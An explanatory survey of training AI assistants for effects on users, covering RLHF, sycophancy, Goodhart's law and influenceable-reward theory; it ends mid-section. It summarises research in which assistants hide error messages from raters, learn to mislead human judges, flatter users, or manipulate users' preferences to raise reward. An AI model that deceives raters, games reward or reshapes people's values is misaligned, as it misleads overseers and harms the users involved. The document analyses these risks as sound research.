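# Training AI systems for their effects on users' beliefs, skills and wellbeing

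## What it means to train for an effect on the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece. A developer first trains the model to predict large amounts of existing text. A second stage, post-training, uses examples and rewards to shape how the model behaves in conversation. A reward is a number that training pushes the model to increase. Most developers base it on the text of an answer or on someone's immediate opinion of that text. Some researchers want to base it instead on what the user believes after the conversation, what the user can do without help, or how well the user's life goes.

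Suppose a student asks an AI assistant for help with a homework problem. A jacket costs 60 dollars after a 20 percent discount, and the student has to find the original price. The answer is 75 dollars, because 60 is 80 percent of 75. Three companies each train an assistant for this student. The first rewards its assistant when the assistant's answer is correct. The second rewards its assistant when the student clicks the thumbs-up button. The third waits a week, gives the student a similar problem to solve without the assistant, and rewards the assistant if the student solves it correctly.

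The three assistants could start as the same model and give the same reply on the first day, but after enough training their replies would probably differ. The first company's reward does not favour an explanation over a bare "75". The second company's reward favours whatever pleases a student with homework due, which may well be a friendly, finished solution to copy. The third company's reward favours replies after which students can do discount problems. The company would have to find out whether those are hints, worked examples or questions.

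### How post-training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using one or more reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Updating changes the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how probable each next piece of text is.

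For the jacket problem, the model might write four answers, ending in 75, 75, 72 and 48. A program that checks the final number gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. One widely used family of algorithms compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The developer repeats this over thousands of problems. If all four answers get the same reward, they all equal the average, and the comparison doesn't change the weights.

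*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds by how answers are judged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns form by imitating example answers. Preference tuning teaches taste, with a second model, trained on people's choices, as the judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the judge is a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a number. The first company's assistant belongs to this last kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses much the same division and adds that developers of leading models now run many rounds of all three.

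Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference tuning. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave it the shape that OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For some 13,000 prompts they collected example answers, which they trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate. For 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its score. The difference between two scores stands for the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other:

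probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the contractor is equally likely to choose either, and if A scores 2 points higher, the contractor would choose A about 88 percent of the time. In the last step, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with the reward model's score as the reward, so no person had to read the answers. A penalty kept the model close to the version trained on the examples, because a model optimized too strongly for a learned score tends to produce text that scores well without being better.

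This worked very well by the measure Ouyang and colleagues chose. Contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers acknowledged that these preferences came from a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and that the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A contractor who compares two replies to the jacket problem is also not the student who has to hand in the homework and take next week's test.

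That was the recipe in 2022, but developers now use other AI models for much of the comparing and spend a growing share of computing power on training with verifiable rewards. Some also train several specialised models and combine their skills in a final one. Lambert treats RLHF as one component among several.

### Notation and four kinds of objective

Let x be the prompt and y the text that the model writes in response. Let z be the user's state before reading y, and z' the state afterwards, where a state is everything true of the user's mind at that time, including beliefs, skills, mood and preferences. The rating r is a judgement of the answer or conversation, made before its consequences are known. It can come from the user, a hired contractor, or a reward model that imitates contractors. The outcome U is what happens to the user, or changes in them, over a period after the conversation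 called the horizon. The third company's horizon is a week.

These quantities form a chain:

- the model draws y from a probability distribution π(y | x), which training can change;
- the user's state moves from z to z' with a probability P(z' | z, x, y);
- U follows from z' and from a good deal else, such as the lesson that the student's teacher gives on Thursday.

Standard RLHF looks for the π that makes the following as large as possible:

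average of r(x, y) − β × (distance between π and the starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Neither z' nor U appears in the expression. Lambert contrasts RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change its surroundings. A thermostat switches on the heater, the room warms, and the warmer room is the next state. Standard RLHF has no such transition, because prompts come from a fixed dataset and a single answer completes the episode. In the student's case, the episode ends once the reward model has produced its score, before anybody has read the reply. Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer episode, in which case the user's next message enters training and provides some information about z'.

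Four objectives follow, according to where in the chain the reward sits.

| The reward depends on | In the homework case | When the number exists |
|---|---|---|
| y | A program checks that the answer is 75 | Within seconds, with no person involved |
| r | The student clicks thumbs-up, or a reward model predicts what a contractor would prefer | At once, or when the chat closes |
| a measurement of z' | The student takes a short quiz, without help, as the chat closes | Minutes later, if the student agrees to take it |
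| U | The student solves the phone problem | A week later, if the company can still reach the student |

None of the three companies used the quiz. It measures something different from the test a week later, since a student can follow a method in the evening and forget it by the next Monday. The word "measurement" matters because nobody observes z' directly. Quiz answers, questionnaire replies and later messages only give some evidence of it.

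Real systems mix these objectives. OpenAI says its reward signals are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The first four criteria concern y, and the last is r. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

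A company can also have an aim about z' or U and still train on y. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable where the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, while someone who has said they want to improve may not endorse the same reliance. Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training. However, a grader that compares answers with such a document sees only text, so it can judge whether a reply to the student looks like good teaching, but it can't tell whether the student learned anything.

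A company's public statement of purpose can refer to a later step in the chain than its rewards do. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts less weight on time spent than on whether people leave having done what they came for. That goal concerns U, but a student who came for a number to copy meets it as soon as "75" appears on the screen, whether or not they learn anything.

### Proxies and sycophancy

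A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the outcome they want. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". If the goal is for the student to understand percentages, a correct answer, a thumbs-up and a quiz score are all proxies. The test a week later is a closer proxy, but still a proxy, because one problem about a phone is a small sample of what a person understands. How good a proxy is depends on the user. For a shop assistant who needs the old price for a label, checking the final number covers nearly everything that matters.

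A well-known weakness of ratings as a proxy is that people often rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the evidence does not justify. If the student writes, "I got 72, is that right?" and the assistant says yes, its agreement is sycophantic. An assistant can also give the correct answer, 75, and still be sycophantic by calling the student's reasoning excellent. A program that checks only the final number would give that second reply full marks. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the position, the work or the person.

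Other definitions of sycophancy are wider or narrower. Anthropic, in an account of how it protects users, describes sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models that openly contradict a fact to side with a user's error, and only one with models that quietly lower their standards for a user. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts were divided on whether softened feedback or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy.

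The disagreement affects which models count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point to one test, of giving in to factual pushback, that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, and another, of validation and framing in personal advice, that ranks it as the least. A claim that a training method "reduces sycophancy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it is based on.

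Sycophancy here means unjustified agreement or praise. It includes tacit agreement, such as continuing from a student's incorrect 72 without comment, but not warmth in itself. Sycophancy is a property of the response y, so one can judge it against the evidence without knowing how the response affected the user. That effect can differ from what the presence or absence of sycophancy would suggest. For example, a student may ignore flattery, or may copy out an accurate solution without thinking and get no better at percentages.

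### Beliefs, skills and wellbeing

Work on training for effects on users mainly targets their beliefs, skills or wellbeing. The homework case concerns a skill, and the natural measure is unaided performance, meaning how well the student does after the assistant is taken away. Several groups have trained tutoring systems to increase learning gain, the improvement in test performance from before to after tutoring.

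Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an effect on beliefs in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, yet participants rated its replies as better. In the notation above, the same y raised r and moved z' in a direction that few people would choose for a friend. The study measured convictions and intentions, which are part of z', but not how many of the conflicts were later resolved. The researchers also couldn't know who had been right in these private disputes. In their companion experiments they used written scenarios in which a crowd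 of outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effect was larger.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes over time, as distinct from momentary pleasure. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may even be true, but repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. This example is an illustration rather than a finding, but it identifies a harm that comes from the whole series of conversations, so rating single replies would miss it. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing.

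Of the three targets, skills look the easiest to measure, because a third party can mark a test. Beliefs are harder because many of them concern questions with no known right answer. Measures of wellbeing rely heavily on self-report questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and people disagree about what a good life is.

### Training changes the text, and success lies in the person

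The central difficulty is that training can change only π(y | x), the probabilities of the outputs, while success depends on z' and U, which concern a person who is rarely observed during training. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms seldom learn whether a conversation later changed what the user did, improved what they knew, or helped with the problem they came with. Finding out requires follow-up, and the results are sparse and noisy compared with the usual training signals.

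The starting state is hidden as well. Two students can type the same question about the jacket, one because of a slip and the other because they have never understood what a percentage is a percentage of. The prompt x is the same, but their starting states z differ, so different replies would help them most. A contractor rating replies to that prompt cannot tell which student is asking.

The cause of a change in the user is also hard to identify. A program can mark four answers to one problem and compare them, but nobody can try a hint and then a worked example on the same student in the same state, because reading the hint changes the student. If the student solves the phone problem a week later, the cause may be the hint, the teacher or a friend. To separate these, a company needs either many students and some form of random assignment, or a simulated user, which is a second language model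 that plays the student and can start again from the same point.

Even pleasing the user is an unstable target for training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the mathematics of reinforcement learning to control problems, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, however, change with experience. A student may click thumbs-up on Sunday night and wish on Friday, after failing a test, that the assistant had been less obliging, but the rating collected on Sunday records only the first opinion.

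Collecting rewards based on effects on users is also more expensive. The final stage of the 2022 recipe used 31,000 prompts, and a reward model scored the responses without a human reading them. To collect one reward per prompt for the same number of prompts, the third company would have to find 31,000 students, wait a week, and persuade each of them to take a test.

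## Theory: why a high rating need not mean a later benefit

The answers people rate highest are sometimes also the ones that help them most. If this were always so, developers could rely on ratings alone and avoid the expense of follow-up tests. But the highest-rated answer can fail to be the most helpful for three separate reasons: people want different things in the moment than they do on reflection, raters see only part of what a system did, and an answer can change the judgement of the person rating it.

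### From an answer to its consequences

Suppose a tenant whose heating broke two weeks ago asks an assistant to write an angry email to the landlord. The assistant writes a draft. The tenant reads it, or perhaps only the opening lines, and becomes more certain that the law allows withholding rent. The tenant then sends the email or deletes it. Days later, the landlord repairs the heating or starts an eviction. At each step, developers and researchers commonly measure something that is easier to measure than what matters.

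| Link | What matters | Common proxy | What the proxy can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The draft is accurate and fits the case | A reward model's score | Facts outside the prompt, such as the lease |
| Reading | What the tenant takes in | A contractor's reading of the same text, or time spent in the chat | The tenant skims, or misreads a condition |
| Changed state | What the tenant now believes, and how firmly | A thumbs-up, or acceptance of the answer | The size and direction of the change |
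| Action | Whether the tenant sends the email | A stated intention | A change of mind overnight |
| Outcome | Whether the heating works again, and at what cost | A remark in a later chat | Tenants who never come back |

According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), whether people accept an AI system's advice is a poor guide to what they believe. In that experiment, people could keep the same final decision while becoming more or less confident in it, and some moved away from the AI system's position. People also don't always act on their beliefs, so a tenant can be convinced and still send nothing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures changes in belief and behaviour separately.

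The last link is the hardest to attribute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, counts an action as regretted only if the user explicitly connects both the action and the regret to the AI system. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts, but a remark about a terrible decision last week does not. This rule prevents the assistant from being blamed for a friend's advice, but it misses users who regret sending an email and don't tell the assistant.

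### Wanting one thing now and another on reflection

At eleven at night the tenant wants a stinging email, but by morning mostly wants a warm flat. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this kind of conflict mathematically for online media in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, a platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

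The model splits a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and counts system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Each item, such as a video, is worth v on average to system 2, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability s. Once system 2 has had enough, the person still can't leave until system 1 lets go, and system 1 wants one more item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Adding up the two phases gives:

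expected session length = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − p/(1 − p)

Take v = 2, s = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session lasts 5 items and is worth 5. If the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest longer, so that s rises to 0.9, sessions last 10 items and are worth 10. If it instead finds more moreish content, so that p rises to 5/6, sessions also last 10 items but are worth nothing. The platform sees the same session length in both cases. If p rises any further, the person foresees a loss and stops visiting, so session length drops from 10 to zero.

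Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that a platform that maximises session length, and can vary only moreishness, leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. They also show that if the more tempting content is also more valuable, benefit can rise with session length for a while before it falls.

This model doesn't include ratings, so applying it to them also requires assuming that the impulsive side strongly influences an immediate rating. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) brings the idea closer to AI assistants. A therapy chatbot that mostly affirms may keep people talking longer while delaying their progress, whereas a student may need a longer conversation with a tutor. Shirali points out that training on preference comparisons usually assumes that people's choices match their interests. If they do, maximising engagement serves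 the user.

Shirali then asks whether users could steer such a system themselves by refusing what tempts them. Refusing means giving up something now for a benefit that comes only later. If a tempting item is worth 8 to the user and a better one 10, refusing benefits only users who plan more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead. If the tempting item is worth 9, the threshold is 10. These thresholds apply when other users' habits dominate what the system offers by default. A button for signalling disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the items are worth 8 and 10, pressing the button subtracts 1, and tempting content holds people twice as long as the better kind, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The calculation assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which is hard for someone using a therapy chatbot to judge.

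### Judging without seeing everything

A person with stable preferences can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of an assistant that installs software while a rater sees only the log. The installation fails, and the assistant can suppress the error message. A rater who isn't suspicious enough of a clean log will prefer a run that hides the error to one that shows it, and training will reinforce the hiding.

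Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each state of the world always looks the same to the rater, although different states may look alike.
- The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by their expected value under that belief, with the same preference formula that standard RLHF uses.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if the rater had seen everything.

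Under these conditions, RLHF favours the policy (the way of behaving) with the highest apparent value, which is the value the rater would expect from what is visible. Suppose policy A is truly best but doesn't have the highest apparent value, while policy B has the highest apparent value but isn't truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that B must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with A. In deceptive inflation, B has a higher apparent value than A, and the rater overestimates B by more on average. In overjustification, B has a lower true value than A, and the rater underestimates B by less.

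The proof uses the fact that, on average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. B looks better than A but is worse, so this difference is larger for B. B must therefore have more overestimation than A, less underestimation, or both.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed but makes the overall result worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, an assistant fills the log with detail because the rater would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step. They ran small simulations of both failures, and the behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

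The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it doesn't apply to tasks where some policy is best by both standards. A developer who knows what the rater believes can also do better. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into training, the system found the truly best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had not. In practice, raters' beliefs vary and are hard to know.

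This framework also covers what happens to the tenant afterwards, if we treat that as something the rater never sees. A contractor who rates the email can't tell whether the assistant looked up the tenancy law or made it up, and won't learn how the landlord replied. Six citations of statutes make the draft look well researched. If they are irrelevant, the contractor has overestimated the draft. If they are correct but three polite lines would have got the heating fixed sooner, the assistant has overjustified. One proposed remedy is hindsight feedback, given after some of the consequences are known.

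### When the answer changes the judge

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the world. This deliberately excludes cases such as a system that manages someone's savings and also assures them that the savings are growing. A chat assistant is always like that system, because the answer the user rates is itself an attempt to inform or persuade them. In the notation of the previous section, the user rates the answer after reading it, in a state z' that the answer helped to produce. If the email convinces the tenant that the law is on their side, the tenant will judge the email with that belief in mind. Showing the tenant everything the assistant did wouldn't necessarily undo this effect.

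This account fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which sycophantic answers raised both people's certainty and their ratings. People rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher, and they trusted the system's competence 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more. The experiments can't show how much of the higher rating came from the changed belief and how much from the pleasure of being agreed with.

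Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the results were correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After RLHF, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models used for the story questions, judges accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards.

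This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain on the programming task, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original result is best read as showing that a model can learn only to persuade when neither it nor the reward model has the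 evidence needed to answer the question.

### A worked example: quality and flattery

All three causes let something into the rating that doesn't belong to the benefit. A small calculation shows when this is a nuisance and when it does harm. Suppose that each answer has a quality q and an amount of flattery f, and that

rating = q + f

benefit = q − f

Across the answers that a model might give, q and f vary independently and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. The assistant writes 16 drafts, and the tenant gets the one with the highest rating. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations (sd) above the mean. For each extra point of rating, expected benefit changes by (var q − var f)/(var q + var f), where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives

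change in expected benefit = 1.77 × (var q − var f) / sd(rating)

With the standard deviation of quality fixed at 1, the results are as follows, up to rounding.

| sd of flattery | Change in rating | Change in quality | Change in flattery | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.97 | +1.58 | +0.39 | +1.18 |
| 1 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +3.18 | +0.98 | +2.20 | −1.22 |

The rating rises most in the row where the tenant ends up worst off. Quality improves in every row, so a developer who inspected the winning drafts would find them better written and better informed than average. In the bottom row, selecting from 100 drafts instead of 16 raises the factor from 1.77 to 2.51 and increases the loss to about 1.74.

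The result depends little on the assumption that quality and flattery are independent. If better drafts also tend to flatter more, the covariance cancels out of the numerator and only sd(rating) changes, which alters the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. The assumption that each unit of flattery does one unit of harm matters much more. If each unit does k units of harm instead, the numerator becomes var q − k × var f, and in the bottom row selection does harm only when k exceeds 0.44. If flattery is harmless, choosing by rating always helps, though less efficiently than choosing by quality.

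The formula depends on how much flattery varies between drafts. If all 16 drafts flatter equally, selection can't add any. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version that doesn't assume normal distributions: choosing the best-rated of N answers makes a property more common exactly when that property is positively correlated with a very high rank among the model's possible answers. The paper derives a similar condition for RLHF itself. In both cases, there is little to amplify if the model almost never endorses a user's error.

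### Goodhart's law

The example is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing a high score partly selects for the difference between the two. Picking among 16 drafts is an example of this kind. In the extremal kind, optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Training can do this because it can make a model produce answers it would almost never have written before. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines the other two. In the causal kind, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising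 the proxy fails to move the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone games the measure.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort cases by what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes extreme. The law is benign if the proxy stops being informative among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising, weak if the goal stays below some limit, and strong if the goal falls toward its minimum. The table's three rows are benign, weak and strong, in that order. They find only the benign kind for normal distributions, but they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy between proxy and goal. In the flattery example the discrepancy is 2f, and only the top row meets this condition.

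El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome also depends critically on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If a few drafts are far more flattering than a bell curve would predict, strong enough selection will pick those drafts, and even the case in the top row can become a loss.

### Where ratings and benefits agree

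The top row is realistic for many tasks. Anderson and colleagues want a separate mode for wellbeing, but they accept that preference training works well when people can judge success at once, such as whether the answer followed the instructions, the explanation was clear or the code ran. Someone searching for a clause in a lease can see whether it is there, and a reader with the document can check a summary against it. In these cases quality varies a lot between answers and is easy to see, so flattery has little influence on the rating. Chandna and colleagues obtained their 23-point rise in accuracy with a reward model trained on general human preferences, once it was given the story. Code belongs in the top row only if people can tell whether it is correct. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program can pass those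 and still be wrong.

Even when a question invites flattery, answers that correct the user often get higher ratings. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the top-scored answer from larger and larger samples increased agreement with the error on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

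People's recorded choices are similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference concerned claims on which the user was right, so agreeing was accurate. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values. The margin therefore depends on the raters, their instructions and the task.

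Most sycophancy may start before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is compatible with the flattery example, which concerns only what selection adds to a model's habits, whatever their origin. But a developer who fixed the ratings could still end up with a flattering assistant.

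## Theory: what follows when an objective rewards changes in people

A developer who distrusts ratings could instead reward an assistant for how satisfied its users are over the following months. But satisfaction depends on what people want, and an assistant that talks with someone every day can change what they want. Its reward can then rise either because the person's life gets better by their existing standards or because they adopt standards that are easier to meet.

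### A person whose standards can change

Suppose someone sings in an amateur choir and chats with a companion bot in the evenings. Call the singer's present outlook state A. In state A, a week with the choir is worth 6. The bot can spend one week talking the singer out of going. That week is worth 0. Afterwards the singer is in state B for good, stays at home with the bot, and rates each week at 10. By the standards of state A, each of those weeks is worth −5. In state B, the singer would give a week with the choir only 2. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

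| | As A judges | As B judges | As the singer judges at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot leaves the singer alone | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 60 |
| The bot talks the singer out of the choir | 0 + 9 × (−5) = −45 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 | 90 |

A system that adds up weekly satisfaction will prefer 90 to 60, and a survey in week ten will find a contented user.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

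- the states of the outside world (the singer goes to choir or stays at home);
- the person's possible cognitive states θ (here A and B), which include any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how the person judges events;
- the actions open to the system;
- a transition rule T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to s' and θ';
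- a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

In our notation, θ is part of the user's state z. Actions can change θ, and every R_θ can score every step, including steps the person lives through in another state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. The singer's case is ambiguous because A and B disagree about what the bot should do. The mathematics doesn't determine whose judgement should count, but once a designer chooses, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

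The total of 90 also depends on adding numbers the singer gives in state A to numbers the singer gives in state B. If the singer merely uses bigger numbers in state B, so that a 10 there means the same as a 5 in state A, moving is worth 45 and staying is worth 60. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense, and Carroll and colleagues try not to take a side.

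### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which they call notions of alignment. Six of them would leave the singer alone or could do so.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What the bot does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's state at each step | Talks the singer round (90 against 60) |
| Final reward | The state in which the person ends up | Talks the singer round (90 against 60) |
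| Initial reward | The state in which the person starts | Leaves the singer alone (60 against −45) |
| Natural shifts reward | The states the person would have gone through without the system | Leaves the singer alone (60 against −45) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The state at each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Leaves the singer alone, its only option |
| Myopic reward | The present state, looking one step ahead | Leaves the singer alone (6 against 0) |
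| Privileged reward | A state that the designer picks | Depends on whether the designer picks A or B |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Leaves the singer alone, because A objects |

Real-time and final reward permit the influence because they rely on the changed person's judgments. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but after he is converted he rates each further exposure at +100. Under real-time reward, the system gains reward overall by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, it gains even with a single step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained on clicks to real-time reward, and standard RLHF to final reward, since raters judge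 an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

The initial-reward objective scores outcomes by a person's original preferences rather than their changed ones, but it can lock people into the views they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will work to keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again.

Initial reward can also push people away from the state whose judgement it uses. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would make him miserable. The best policy by the standard of his initial ambition is to encourage him. He becomes a poet, hates it, and rates every step at −10, although the policy scores well on the objective. Myopic reward fails in the same way, and so does natural shifts reward, because Derek would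 have stayed ambitious without the system. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right state, but how to pick it is the original problem.

The two remaining notions are much safer, mostly because they rarely let the system act. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, admits a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among the admitted policies, it picks one that no other can improve on under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies in five small examples. Under constrained real-time reward, the best policy was inaction in all five, if a recommender's default of showing ordinary news counts as inaction. Under ParetoUD, it was inaction in four. In the fifth, the ParetoUD policy makes a man called Charlie more anxious about dehydration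 so that he drinks more water. All of Charlie's possible selves prefer the result, but Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

A better formula can't solve the whole problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has energy, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so any rule that uses only those must treat the two cases alike. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone is relying on something outside the model, such as what exercise and conspiracy theories do to people.

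### How far ahead the system looks

Over H weeks, leaving the singer alone yields a total reward of 6H, while persuading the singer to change yields 10(H − 1). Persuasion yields more when H exceeds 2.5, so from three weeks onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite settings with two reward functions and a predictable, irreversible change between them. If the changed person's average reward per step can exceed the best average available without the change, real-time reward favours the change over a long enough horizon. This holds however much reward is lost during persuasion, because the loss happens once and the gain continues.

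This suggests keeping horizons short, since a system can't learn a ten-step manipulation if training ends each episode after five steps. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today and damages their trust later, so training discourages it only if the horizon is long enough to include the damage. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence yields a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 per step. Influence earns more total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

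### Influence incentives as causal paths

An objective creates an influence incentive when the system can score higher by changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a graphical test for this that Everitt and colleagues had published a year earlier. The test uses a diagram of the system's action, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward, with an arrow wherever one of these directly affects another. An incentive to control a fact is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action through that fact to the reward. Whether the incentive exists depends on the sizes of these effects.

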